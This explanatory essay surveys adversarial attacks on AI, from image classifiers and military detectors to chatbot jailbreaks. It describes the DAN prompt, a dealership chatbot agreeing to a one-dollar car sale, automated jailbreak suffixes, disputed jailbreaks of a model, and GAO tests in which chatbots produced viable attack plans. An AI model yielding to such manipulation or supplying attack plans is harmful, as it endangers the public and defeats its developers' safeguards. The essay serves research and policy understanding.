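The RAND researchers concluded that attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to the Defense Department than academic research implies, because an enemy can usually find a cheaper and more effective method. The researchers also failed to reproduce some published attacks, and suspected that the papers had shown only the best examples.

The study covered only attacks "designed to hide objects", which is an important limit. Red could also use decoys, which make the AI report equipment that isn't there and waste the time of the people who check. The researchers left decoys out because of limited time and resources and the sponsor's preference. Their opening example, the turtle, is therefore a kind of false alarm they didn't study. The inflatable tanks that the Allies used to mislead German reconnaissance before D-Day, Comiter's main historical analogy, were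 also decoys. In video, it is also easier to fool the AI with a decoy than to hide a vehicle from it, just as it is easier to fake a stop sign than to hide one.

Comiter and the RAND researchers also seem to disagree about repairs. Comiter calls the weakness impossible to patch, but Zhang and colleagues write that once Blue has found a particular attack, it can often protect a model against it quite easily by retraining. Both can be right, since retraining removes one pattern but others may remain. Noticing the attack is harder for Blue, because an attack that hides something produces no alarm.

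### Stop signs in official reports

The stop sign example had appeared in policy writing before Comiter used it. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a February 2018 report by researchers from Oxford, Cambridge, OpenAI and other institutions, suggests that attackers might crash self-driving cars by changing a few pixels in an image of a stop sign. This mixes two kinds of attack, since someone at the roadside can change the sign but not the pixels in a car's camera. The report recommends, in general terms, that policymakers work closely with technical researchers, and that researchers take misuse seriously and borrow methods from computer security, such as red teaming (hiring people to attack a system to find its weaknesses).

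The Congressional Research Service, which briefs members of the US Congress, used two of the demonstrations in *Artificial Intelligence and National Security*. The report describes researchers with access to an image classifier "on a semiautonomous vehicle" who used tape to make it read a stop sign as a speed limit sign. It is right about the misreading and the researchers' access, but wrong that the classifier was on such a vehicle. It then describes MIT researchers who got a picture of guns labelled "helicopter" without such access. Together, the examples illustrate the difference between white-box and black-box attacks, which most newspapers had left out. The service used them to argue for better data security and testing.

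In 2021, the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence told Congress and the president that attacks on commercial machine-learning systems were already happening and that developers had treated protection as an afterthought. It asked for dedicated red teams and a national framework for checking that AI systems are reliable.

A committee of the US National Academies examined the problem for the Air Force. A chapter of its study, *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), correctly reports that the stop sign was misclassified as a speed limit sign. However, it attributes the error to added "noise", in a passage about changes that may be invisible to people, although the stickers used were plainly visible.

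The committee's finding about practicality is stronger than the evidence for it. The committee says that existing research considers attacks requiring "unimpeded access to an underlying AI model", and that ordinary security makes these unlikely to be practical. But researchers had been publishing black-box attacks for years, including the one on Google's Cloud Vision, and RAND's classifier did badly against an enemy with no access. Later in the same chapter, the committee acknowledges that attacks can transfer from a model the enemy can reach to one it can't. RAND's drone trial gives a better reason to doubt that attacks are practical, because physical patches often fail even when the attacker knows everything about the model.

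The committee recommended that the Air Force fund research on how much ordinary performance a system loses when engineers make it more resistant to attack. It also recommended that the Air Force apply to AI the Defense Department's "zero trust" strategy, which requires continual verification of every user, device and piece of data. The committee considered conventional break-ins the more likely danger, and often the larger one.

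### Research money

The clearest practical result is Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD), a research programme that the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) announced in February 2019. DARPA's *Defending Against Adversarial Artificial Intelligence* (2019) justified the programme with "a commonly cited example", in which stickers caused the machine learning "used by a self-driving car" to misread a stop sign as a 45 mph speed limit sign. DARPA said that in a real attack the car would accelerate through the stop sign. Unlike Comiter, DARPA kept the 45 mph label, but both described the classifier as part of a car.

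DARPA's call for proposals, *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)* (2019), is more precise. It mentions "placing stickers on a street sign" only as an example of a physical attack, and notes that most research so far concerned digital images. But it wrongly claims that nobody had published a physical attack on audio systems. Carlini and colleagues had played garbled commands to phones across a room in 2016.

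DARPA planned GARD to run for 48 months and wanted defences against whole classes of attack, because earlier defences had each stopped one method and then failed against the next. It asked for theory, new defences and a way to compare them in realistic scenarios. To keep the comparison fair, no organisation could both build defences and run the tests. Intel, which led one team with the Georgia Institute of Technology, called the work a multimillion-dollar effort and illustrated its announcement with a photograph of an adversarial T-shirt.

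GARD's founder, Hava Siegelmann, told Communications of the ACM that when she showed DARPA colleagues an adversarial example she had made, they began screaming that the room wasn't secure enough. She hasn't made the example public. It is hard to prove that a demonstration like this caused a budget decision.

Funding to address adversarial weaknesses in AI was modest. *The 3 major security threats to AI* (Strout, 2019) cites an estimate by Jason Matheny, who then directed a security research centre at Georgetown University, that less than 1% of the money going into AI was spent on them. *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (DefenseScoop, 2024) reports that the Pentagon requested $10 million for DARPA's GARD programme in its last year. By comparison, DARPA had invested more than $2 billion in AI through one of its campaigns since 2018.

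GARD produced free testing tools and developed defences, some of them with Google researchers. DARPA passed some of these to the Pentagon's central AI office. Matt Turek, a senior DARPA official, explained their purpose with a new hypothetical example, a sticker that might make software "misclassify that tank as a school bus".

### From defending models to attacking vehicles

DARPA's next programme starts from a more sceptical position. *Future Program* (2025), an early DARPA notice about it, cites the panda paper first. But *SABER*, the programme's main page, points out that researchers usually test such attacks in much more controlled conditions than those on a battlefield, and that the attacks "have not been practically demonstrated in operational settings". It concludes that the risks to military systems are largely unknown.

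That summary is more careful than RAND's. RAND tested a toy classifier, three public or home-made detectors and some simulations, but no system that the military had deployed. The results suggest that hiding things from military AI is difficult, but they can't establish how a real system would behave.

DARPA's SABER programme will assemble a red team to attack autonomous ground vehicles and aircraft that could enter service within one to three years. *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) lists ordinary cameras and laser sensors for the ground vehicle, and ordinary and thermal cameras for the drone. The team will have to consider effects on several sensors and will receive different amounts of information about its targets, much as in RAND's five-step test. Both hacking specialists and people who make adversarial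 objects can apply, because DARPA intends to combine them. In a DARPA article, programme manager Nathaniel Bastian says nobody has fully explored how an enemy could combine such methods.

### Legal duties and a shared vocabulary

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires high-risk AI systems to have a suitable level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, this must include protections against poisoned training data, attacks on confidentiality, and adversarial examples or model evasion, described as "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake".

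The article doesn't mention the panda or stop sign examples. Its definition of adversarial examples is better than those in many news stories because it doesn't require the change to be invisible. The article doesn't set a test or an acceptable success rate, so its practical meaning depends on technical standards and on how regulators interpret "where appropriate". The law's focus on high-risk uses resembles Comiter's plan, but regulating by risk is common, so the resemblance isn't evidence that he influenced the law.

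The American equivalents are less strict. The Food and Drug Administration's draft guidance treats model evasion as one of several cybersecurity threats to medical devices. The taxonomy from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose latest edition appeared in 2025, imposes no duties and is meant to give engineers and officials common names for attacks. It is less reliable as a source of evidence, because its introduction presents staged demonstrations as real incidents.

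Adversarial examples appear in the taxonomy as "evasion" attacks, in the part on predictive AI, which covers systems such as classifiers. The subject has grown to include generative AI, and a separate part covers prompt injection and other attacks on language models. The 2025 edition also discusses AI agents, which can take actions as well as answer questions.

### Agents in 2026

AI agents have since attracted much of the official attention. In January 2026, NIST asked the public for advice on securing them and gave prompt injection as an example of the danger. In June, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, called the weaponization of AI models concerning, according to Stassis's *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation* (2026).

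The US Army wants agents that read data from its many network sensors and act against intruders automatically. *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won't run up token costs* (Lawrence, 2026) quotes an official who worries about having "a bunch of agents roaming around" that an enemy could attack. If that happened, software meant to defend the network would give the enemy another way in. Stickers on a sign can make a model give a wrong answer, but an attacker who takes over one of these agents may also be able to use the access the Army has given it.

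## Whether attackers use these methods

Researchers made the panda, the turtle and the stickered stop sign, but people who cite them as dangers usually assume that criminals, vandals or enemy soldiers would want to do something similar. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues tested that assumption in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) by looking for a real product or service that someone would have reason to attack with a change too small for people to notice. They couldn't find a convincing one. One of the five researchers, Ian Goodfellow, had helped create the panda picture four years earlier.

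### Attackers who don't need to hide

More than fifty papers on defences had used roughly the same rules. Under these rules, the attacker receives an ordinary input chosen at random and may change it only within a small fixed limit, like the ε of the panda attack. Gilmer and colleagues compared these rules with the freedom attackers have in practice.

| What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|
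| A given input with a change nobody can detect | None found |
| A given input, changed in any way that keeps its content | A pirated boxing match, cropped or refilmed from a television |
| Anything that seems ordinary to people nearby | A disguise worn past a face-recognition camera and guards |
| Anything that carries a required payload | Spam, malware |
| Anything at all | A fake face used to unlock a stolen phone |

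Attackers do not always benefit from making subtle changes. Someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match has to get past software that compares the stream with the original, but the viewers want the stream to get through and will accept a cropped picture, so a subtle change has no advantage. A spammer writes a message from scratch and has no original to stay close to. Subtlety can sometimes help, for example by delaying detection, but attackers can try an obvious change if a subtle one fails.

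The same reasoning applies to the stop sign, which an attacker can cover or knock over. Knocking it over takes no expertise and works in any light and from any angle, while published sticker designs mostly failed in the later tests on commercial cars. Wind also blows signs down, so self-driving cars have to cope with missing signs even when there is no attacker.

A subtle change can defeat the attacker's purpose. If a cash machine misreads an altered cheque, a bank teller who compares the cheque with the payment will see that the amounts differ. Ordinary forgery may work better because it also fools the teller.

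How well a defence works also depends on which changes the attacker is allowed to make. The best defended network for handwritten digits had withstood every attack within the small-change limit. Gilmer and colleagues ignored the limit and altered only the background around each digit, which left the digits easy to read. The network got all of them wrong. Drawing a line across the digit at a random angle also worked well, and typically took about six tries.

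There is a good case for studying small perturbations, and much of it appears in the same paper. A picture of a panda still shows a panda after its pixels change slightly, so a researcher can test a million altered pictures without asking anyone to relabel them. Larger changes might turn the picture into something else. Goodfellow and his co-authors had meant the small-change test as a toy problem that was easy to score, and hoped that solutions would carry over to harder problems. By 2018 the solutions mostly hadn't, but Goodfellow still considered the work useful basic research. This justifies the panda as an experiment on what networks learn, but not as evidence about what criminals do.

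### What practitioners have met

For *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues asked 139 people who worked with machine learning whether anyone had got around their AI systems. Twenty-four said yes. Only five of the incidents they described were attacks on the machine learning itself, and three of these were evasion. In one, job applicants spammed a system to find out what worked best. The other two were image-recognition errors in autonomous vehicles, and the people who reported them doubted that the errors were deliberately caused.

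Only one answer clearly describes a deliberate evasion, and it doesn't suggest that the applicants computed gradients. The other answers included data breaches and thieves who used a company's computers to mine cryptocurrency. Nine were blank or too vague to classify. The participants were volunteers, so the survey can't establish how common attacks are across the industry.

*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023), a second survey, asked 271 practitioners what access outsiders had to their AI systems. Outsiders could usually either query the model and see its answers or not access it at all. Research on black-box attacks often assumed more queries than real systems allow. The attack that got Google's Cloud Vision to label two skiers "dog" took about 20,000 queries. But every type of attack in the survey was possible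 against some of the systems, and some attacks need few queries.

Public records contain little more evidence that attackers use these methods. For *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, which then held more than 1,600 reports of AI failures. The term "evasion" returned two results and "adversarial machine learning" returned six. A keyword search can miss attacks, since a news report may describe one without using either term. In a talk about the paper, Apruzzese and colleagues said they had found no real incident that came from adversarial examples, by which they meant the kind that researchers make with gradients.

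MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, keeps a catalogue called ATLAS of attacks on AI systems. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2025) examines eight supposedly real-world cases, most of them from ATLAS. Several were academic experiments, and others were weaknesses that outsiders had found and reported to the company concerned. In one case, adding strings of harmless text to malware got it past Cylance, a commercial antivirus product. The weakness was real, and the trick closely resembles spammers' tactic twenty years ago of adding innocent words to e-mails.

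The clearest crime among the eight cases was a fraud against a Chinese government tax system that used facial recognition. The thieves stole photographs, animated them with deepfakes, and obtained $77 million through false invoices. They deceived the software with realistic faces, unlike the panda attack, which exploits a change to the image that means nothing to a person.

### Blurry logos and missing letters

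Apruzzese and colleagues also looked for attacks that nobody had reported. A security company gave them records from its phishing detector, which uses image classifiers to spot fake login pages that imitate well-known brands. In July 2022 the detector gave uncertain results for 9,174 pages, which were passed to human analysts. The researchers went through about 4,600 of these pages to find 100 that might be adversarial examples.

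The tricks on those 100 pages were simple, and some pages used several. Twenty-five pages altered the style of the company's name, 23 had a blurry logo, and 20 had cropped something. Others left out the name or the logo, or misspelled words such as "password". A detector that identifies a brand by its logo has nothing to compare if the logo is missing. Phishers had used similar methods against text-reading software for decades.

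The researchers thought the attackers probably hadn't used gradients to find these tricks, but acknowledged that they couldn't be certain without asking them. Their answer to whether real attackers compute gradients, on a slide near the end of their talk, was "We cannot prove it (yet)."

Their sample is also weak because it contains only pages that the detector classified with low confidence. A really successful attack would get a page classified as harmless with high confidence, and that page might never reach an analyst. The study is therefore good evidence that crude evasion is common, but weaker evidence that sophisticated evasion is rare.

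Phishing is also one of the few crimes in which it matters that people and software see different things, because the page has to look like the real brand to the victim but not to the detector. For *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?* (2023), Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues obtained hundreds of real phishing pages that a commercial detector had failed to classify confidently as phishing. Most were so poorly made that the researchers expected people to be suspicious. They tested a selection on 126 people without mentioning phishing, and some of the better pages deceived nearly everyone, including computer experts. Even these pages didn't need to be indistinguishable from the original, because victims don't have the original beside them.

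### Where evasion is routine

Spammers, malware writers and people who post banned material try to evade detection software every day. What they produce fits the broad definition of an adversarial example but has little in common with the famous pictures. A malware writer can rewrite the whole program as long as it still does its damage, and cheap tools called packers disguise a program's contents without requiring knowledge of the detector's model. Film pirates have hidden movies inside 360-degree videos to get them past YouTube's copyright software.

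The defender can also respond. When spammers began to misspell words that filters looked for, researchers designed a filter that could handle the misspellings. A spam filter may change before the next message arrives, whereas the network in the panda experiment stayed the same while the researchers calculated the attack.

A deployed filter usually has several parts as well. Apruzzese and colleagues, one of whom worked at Facebook's parent company, describe four layers in Facebook's defence against spam. The first looks for signs of automated posting, the second for fake or stolen accounts, and the third for behaviour typical of spammers. Only the fourth examines the content, using the kind of image classifier that researchers often attack. A blocked spammer can't tell which layer caught them, and sending thousands of slightly different pictures to find out would probably trigger the first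 layer.

According to PromptRiskDB, a website that reproduces the ATLAS entry on the case, the fake pages got past the phishing detector's model for comparing logos and layouts, but the detector's other components caught them.

A 2021 competition shows how much easier evasion is when attackers can see a model's scores. Contestants received ten phishing pages and had to change the underlying code, without changing how the pages looked, until seven detectors rated them harmless. Four teams succeeded completely. The winners, two scientists from the security company Kaspersky, used 320 queries and finished on the last of the 42 days. One person working alone used 608 queries and finished in 12 days. Another team made 9,982 queries, probably with an automated program. Researchers usually measure the effort an attack takes by counting queries. By that measure the winners' method took the least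 effort, but two people working for 42 days is seven times the lone contestant's 12 days.

The winners relied on their knowledge of web pages rather than on gradients. Visitors couldn't see the changes, so unnoticeable changes can be useful to a phisher. But the changes to the code could be any size, which the small-perturbation rule wouldn't allow.

### A cardboard box and traffic cones

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who writes about military technology, tells a story in *Four Battlegrounds* (2023) about a robot that DARPA had built to detect people. Engineers spent six days improving its software while a group of Marines walked around it. On the seventh day, the engineers parked the robot in the middle of a traffic circle and challenged eight Marines to approach from a distance and touch it without being detected.

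All eight avoided detection. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one dressed up as a fir tree. The software had learned to detect people who were walking, and none of these people looked as if they were.

The Marines guessed what the engineers had left out, without access to the model or any calculations. The panda example shows that a network can fail on an input very close to one it handles correctly, after someone has searched for the right change. The box exposed a failure on something that people can easily think of but the training hadn't covered, which is more useful to an engineer deciding what to test next. The box is also closer to what soldiers would do, and it fits RAND's conclusion that an enemy can usually find something cheaper than an adversarial pattern.

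The story is still an anecdote about one prototype on one day, and Scharre heard it from a DARPA official. It includes no detection rate for other disguises or for soldiers who crawled. More varied training pictures might have solved the problem with the box, but the next group of Marines would presumably have found another way to evade the system.

The traffic cones were a real attack on cars in ordinary service. In July 2023 a San Francisco group called Safe Street Rebel showed people how to disable Waymo and Cruise driverless taxis by putting a cone on the hood. The cars stayed put until somebody removed the cone. The group opposed plans to let the companies expand in the city, and Waymo called the protest vandalism. State regulators approved the expansion the following month.

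The software may have correctly detected an obstruction and stopped, which is a sensible response, without mislabeling anything. A more accurate classifier might not have helped, because the protesters were exploiting the car's caution and the absence of a driver to remove the cone. Making the car less cautious could endanger people. The panda experiment can't reveal a problem like this, because GoogLeNet only labeled images and took no action based on the labels.

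The cones also show that attackers may have more modest aims than those described in policy reports. The Belfer Center report describes a hypothetical terrorist who wants to make self-driving cars crash, but the people who used the cones only wanted the cars to stop.

### What an almost empty record can prove

The lack of known incidents could mean that attackers aren't interested, but it could also mean that few targets have been worth the trouble. In 2019 Finlayson could find no insurer that used image classifiers to approve claims, so a dishonest dermatologist had no such system to attack. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Lohn and colleagues, 2023) summarises a workshop of experts from industry, government, universities and law. The participants expected attacks to become more common where defeating a model would bring money or a strategic advantage. They knew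 of some evidence that real hackers had exploited deep-learning systems, but most attacks had taken place in research.

The tax fraud and the tens of thousands of attempts to get past ID.me's face checks during the pandemic both support the point about money. Criminals attack image-recognition systems that control payments, and so far they seem to have needed only masks, stolen photographs and deepfakes.

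The lack of known incidents is fairly good evidence that attackers are not altering stop signs, but poor evidence that they are not evading fraud filters. Odd stickers on a sign at the scene of a crash would be hard to miss, and investigators of the best-known crashes found none. A slightly altered file that got past a fraud filter might go unnoticed.

Companies also have reasons to keep quiet about successful attacks, and the public databases depend heavily on what companies, researchers and journalists disclose. The databases may also miss ordinary people who use these methods. Members of the public who wear patterned clothing to defeat surveillance cameras probably make the most direct use of designs derived from these experiments, but nobody would report it as an incident when the clothing works.

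Cost may explain more than any of these. Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, wrote in 2022 that the expensive part for a criminal is building a tool that produces many different attacks without leaving a recognisable pattern, not calculating an adversarial example. If he is right, free software for computing gradients won't be enough to make the method popular with criminals.

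### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

More recent work hasn't documented a real attacker using gradient-based methods either. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), on software that detects network intrusions, repeats that there is no concrete evidence of a real intruder using gradients to evade detection. It bases this on work by Apruzzese and colleagues, not on a new search. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes a gradient-based attack by researchers on a detector in use. It acknowledges that a criminal might instead try random changes and keep whichever works best.

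Attackers have found other ways into AI systems. Smith and Ingram (2025), in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, argue that breaking into the surrounding software is often more practical than a mathematical attack on the model. In early 2024 researchers found more than 100 malicious models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and more turned up in early 2025. Opening one could run the attacker's code on the developer's computer. These were real attacks on people who build AI, and they didn't require a model to misread anything.

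Raff and colleagues expect this to change eventually. As companies fix their ordinary security problems, attacking the model may become the easiest option left. They consider governments, banks and companies that supply models to others the most exposed. Products that customers install on their own computers are a particular concern because an attacker can take the model apart and gain the full access that most of the famous demonstrations assumed.

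They also calculate how common attacks must be before a defence is worth its cost in ordinary accuracy. Suppose a model has accuracy *A*, a share *p* of its inputs are attacks, and every attack succeeds. A defended model loses *z* in accuracy but makes no more errors on attacks than on other inputs. If all errors cost the same, the two models do equally well when

*z* = *A* · *p*

If a model is 95% accurate and attacks make up 1% of its inputs, a defence is worthwhile only if it lowers accuracy by less than 0.95 percentage points. Many defences lower it by more. But errors are rarely all equally harmful. If a successful attack does 100 times as much harm as an ordinary mistake, the break-even loss rises to about 48 points. A bank might therefore have good reason to defend a model against very rare attacks, while a photo app could reasonably ignore attacks that happen every day.

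## Viral chatbot jailbreaks as successors

Since late 2022, many people have attacked AI systems for fun simply by typing, though there is little sign that criminals attack them by computing gradients. A *jailbreak* is a prompt that gets a language model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. The term comes from phones, and Vice explained that people jailbreak an iPhone to use apps that Apple hasn't approved. Screenshots of jailbroken chatbots soon replaced the panda and the stickered stop sign as public examples of attacks on AI. They were just as easy to share, and many readers had used the chatbot shown.

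### An alter ego called DAN

Soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Reddit users wrote a prompt that told it to play a different chatbot called DAN, short for "Do Anything Now". Neowin dates the first version to December. People used the prompt to get swearing, slurs and conspiracy theories from ChatGPT, and the business press covered the story in February 2023.

CNBC (2023) tried the prompt. As DAN, ChatGPT praised Donald Trump's record, although it had declined the same question in its usual role. It also wrote a violent haiku but refused to make it more violent, and after a few more questions it went back to its ordinary refusals. CNBC found that the prompt worked "sporadically at best", which matched reports on Reddit. A screenshot can't show how reliably a prompt works, because it records one attempt and people tend to post the ones that succeed. To run a similar check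 on the turtle, a reporter would have needed the printed object and the classifier.

Getahun (2023), in *Breaking ChatGPT*, called DAN an alter ego, and Know Your Meme's *Who (or What) Is ChatGPT Dan?* (2023) compared it to Mr. Hyde. Users had written DAN's character themselves and kept revising it, although these descriptions suggest that the screenshots had revealed a hidden personality. The prompt showed that OpenAI's training had not taught the model to apply its rules consistently when a user presented a request differently.

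Developers hurried to block published prompts and users wrote new ones, in what Scientific American described as a cat-and-mouse game. In early 2023 Alex Albert started Jailbreak Chat, a website where visitors could submit prompts and vote on how well they worked. He told Fortune (2023) that a successful jailbreak felt like unlocking the next level of a video game.

### A Chevrolet for a dollar

In December 2023 a Chevrolet dealership in Watsonville, California, was using a chatbot based on ChatGPT to answer customers' questions. Chris White, a software engineer, seems to have been the first to notice that it would also help with other tasks, including programming. He shared this on Mastodon, according to The Autopian's *Chevy Dealer's AI Chatbot Allegedly Sold A New Tahoe For $1* (2023). Chris Bakke then posted an exchange on X in which the chatbot accepted his offer of one dollar for a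 2024 Chevrolet Tahoe and called it "a legally binding offer – no takesies backsies". Colombia One reported that the post drew more than 20 million views.

The dealership took the chatbot down. DailyAI's *Chevy dealer’s chatbot tricked into selling car for $1* (2023) reports a sale in its headline, but its first sentence mentions only an offer of steep discounts. The chatbot was following Bakke's instructions, and the words "legally binding" don't by themselves create a contract.

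The AI Incident Database's *Chevrolet of Watsonville* page lists the dealership as the party harmed. The case falls between a demonstration and an incident, because the product was in ordinary use but Bakke was testing its limits. It also isn't a typical jailbreak, because the chatbot departed from the dealership's purpose rather than from any safety rule OpenAI had trained it to follow. In Futurism, Landymore called the story a cautionary tale about relying on AI to deal with customers, and the case supports that lesson well.

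A later stunt got chatbots to repeat false information without making them break any rule. In February 2026 the BBC's Thomas Germain spent about 20 minutes writing a fake article that ranked technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs. Within a day ChatGPT and Google's Gemini were repeating it as fact, while Anthropic's Claude reportedly was not, according to The Donut (2026). ChatGPT and Gemini had interpreted the article correctly, but it was an unreliable source.

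### Automated search reaches chatbots

In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) showed that an automated, gradient-guided search like the one behind the panda image also works on language models. Their software finds a string of text that, when added to a forbidden request, makes a model comply. Earlier attempts had mostly failed, partly because software can change a pixel's brightness slightly but can change text only by swapping one piece for another.

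The researchers had full access to Vicuna, a small open model, and got it to produce 99 of 100 harmful behaviours. Strings designed against open models also worked on commercial ones, up to 84% of the time for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, 66% for Google's PaLM-2 and 2.1% for Claude. The researchers suggested that OpenAI's models were more vulnerable because Vicuna had been trained on ChatGPT's answers. If so, transfer depended on what the models had in common, as it had between digit-recognition networks in 2013.

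In The New York Times, Metz (2023) reported that "anyone" could use the method to get nearly unlimited harmful information from "any of the leading chatbots". He gave no success rates, so readers could not know that the attack almost always failed on Claude. He explained the researchers' access to the models better than most reporters covering the turtle had, saying that they had developed the attack on open systems. He also wrote that companies could block the particular strings, but that experts had failed for nearly a decade to stop similar attacks on image recognition. Newspapers abroad, including the Deccan Herald, carried the story.

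Zou and colleagues had told the companies in advance. OpenAI and Google said they were continuing to improve their safeguards, and Anthropic said there was "more work to be done". The researchers drew a pessimistic lesson from the history of adversarial images, writing that developers of vision systems almost never use the best defences because of their drawbacks and narrow scope.

### Two alleged jailbreaks of Fable 5

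Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Separate safety classifiers check requests to the model and pass risky ones, such as those about hacking or biological weapons, to a weaker model. Soon afterwards, someone known online as Pliny the Liberator announced on X that they had "liberated" Fable 5, and posted screenshots of its supposed answers.

Anthropic denied that this was a real jailbreak. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, the company said that some of the answers had not come from Fable 5 and that the others contained only general, public information. Anthropic added that conversation can get past nearly any language model's refusals but doesn't disable the separate classifiers.

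On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards. The company couldn't check users' nationalities quickly enough, so it shut both models off for everyone. 0DIN, which tests models against a catalogue of known jailbreaks, called Pliny's viral post the "proximate cause". Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) instead cites a report by Amazon researchers who had got the model to identify software vulnerabilities.

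The government's letter gave no details, so much of the public account comes from Anthropic, and that account later changed. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described a few minor flaws that were already known. The later post added that the model had written code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic said several weaker models could do the same. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who read the report and said Anthropic wasn't paying her, supported Anthropic's main argument. In an interview quoted by Willison (2026), she described the behaviour as "the model working as intended" for defensive security.

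Fable 5 returned on 1 July, after Anthropic trained a new classifier that it said blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also blocked more harmless programming requests. If Anthropic's account is right, the widely shared screenshots had little to do with the order, and the jailbreak that caused it would have looked to most people like ordinary programming.

### Altered pictures and screenshots compared

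| | Famous altered images | Viral jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| System | Usually a research model that stays the same | A product in daily use |
| Who can do it | Specialists, usually with a copy of the model | Often anyone who can copy a prompt |
| What goes wrong | A wrong label | A broken rule |
| How long it lasts | As long as someone keeps the model | Sometimes only days for one prompt, but new prompts keep appearing |
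| Can a reader check it? | Yes, with the model and some skill | Easily at first, but often not after a change to the product |

Some image attacks and some jailbreaks don't fit this contrast. Google's Cloud Vision was a live product, the note that made a model label an apple an "iPod" took only a pen, and Zou and colleagues' jailbreak search took expertise. Companies also don't always patch jailbreaks quickly. *Fooling AI with poetry* (2026), a New York Times article reprinted in the Irish Times, describes a loophole in Claude that stayed open for weeks after a security firm reported it. Closing the loophole might also have stopped companies from testing their own networks.

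Jailbreaks are better evidence about deployed AI than the panda example because they are performed on the products themselves, but they are usually less well documented. The panda paper specifies the network, the formula and the size of the change, so another researcher can repeat the attack years later. A screenshot of a jailbreak rarely shows how many attempts failed or which version of the model answered, and it is easy to fake. The dispute over Pliny's screenshots was partly about whether Fable 5 had written the answers.

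### A broken rule without a misreading

GoogLeNet misidentified a picture of a panda. By contrast, a jailbroken chatbot that gives someone instructions for a weapon may have understood the request perfectly, and its answer is dangerous only if it is correct. A model with better perception or more knowledge could therefore do more harm when jailbroken. Because a jailbroken model may understand the request, the DAN jailbreak adds little to the argument that AI doesn't understand what it sees or reads.

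Jailbreaks also break rules that companies write and others can dispute, whereas people agree on what a panda is. In the blog post *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days*, Schneier (2026) wrote that the restriction against creating cyberattacks "was bypassed within days". Anthropic held that the reported jailbreaks had reached only a "safety margin" of probably harmless requests, which it blocks as a precaution. Moussouris argued that nobody could remove the disputed ability without making the model worse at fixing bugs. Measuring the model's accuracy could not settle that disagreement.

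Some jailbreaks do involve a misreading. If a prompt gets a separate safety classifier to label a dangerous request harmless, it is an adversarial example in the ordinary sense, like an e-mail that gets past a spam filter. Willison also describes research by Charles Ye, Jasmine Cui and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who found that models can mistake a user's text for their own reasoning. When the researchers reworded attacks that exploit this confusion, without changing their meaning for a human reader, the average success rate fell from 61% to 10%.

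### The panda returns, and signs that give orders

Many chatbots now accept pictures as well as text, so an altered image can also be a jailbreak. According to *When Images Fool AI Models* in Communications of the ACM, Ashwinee Panda, then working with colleagues at Princeton, started from the classic panda photograph. The researchers adjusted its pixels to make three image-accepting models more likely to produce derogatory text, rather than to get the panda labelled "gibbon". The altered picture weakened the models' refusals even for requests the researchers had not optimised it for, including questions about murder. Panda said that changing a few pixels is easier than finding the right words, which fits Zou and colleagues' explanation of why automated attacks on text had been difficult.

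The article also describes work by Alex Robey and colleagues on language models that control robots and self-driving cars. They tested whether an attack could make a car run a red light or a robot hit a person, and Robey said it was easy, with a high success rate. The article doesn't give the rate or say whether the vehicles were real or simulated. Robey argued that companies test their chatbots before release but may not anticipate attacks on another company's product that uses the same model. He also said there had been no significant breakthrough in defences against altered images in five years.

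Misleading text on a sign would work differently from the stop-sign stickers, because the model would read the text correctly and could then follow it. This would be a prompt injection written on an object. A car can't avoid it by ignoring all writing, since road signs are supposed to give instructions, so it would have to distinguish an official detour sign from a placard that someone has left by the road. The closest evidence from 2026 is the experiment in simulated homes, where stickers sometimes led a robot to deliver the wrong object. That robot wasn't following written instructions, so the experiment is only partial evidence about cars that take instructions from signs.

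### How well current models resist

In spring 2026 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, independently tested Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini. Its staff posed as ordinary users and tried to get help planning an attack. GAO's *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026) reports that all four produced usable plans, each in under 12 hours. Every platform refused requests, removed information or suspended accounts at some point, but GAO got around these safeguards with common techniques. It then checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts.

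GAO gave each platform one of two scenarios, so the test shows that a persistent user could succeed but not how often. GAO also concealed which platform produced which plan, so readers can't rank the platforms. The coverage mostly kept to the finding. ABC News' headline, *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026), includes the words "in test", while the headlines about the turtle left out the conditions of that experiment.

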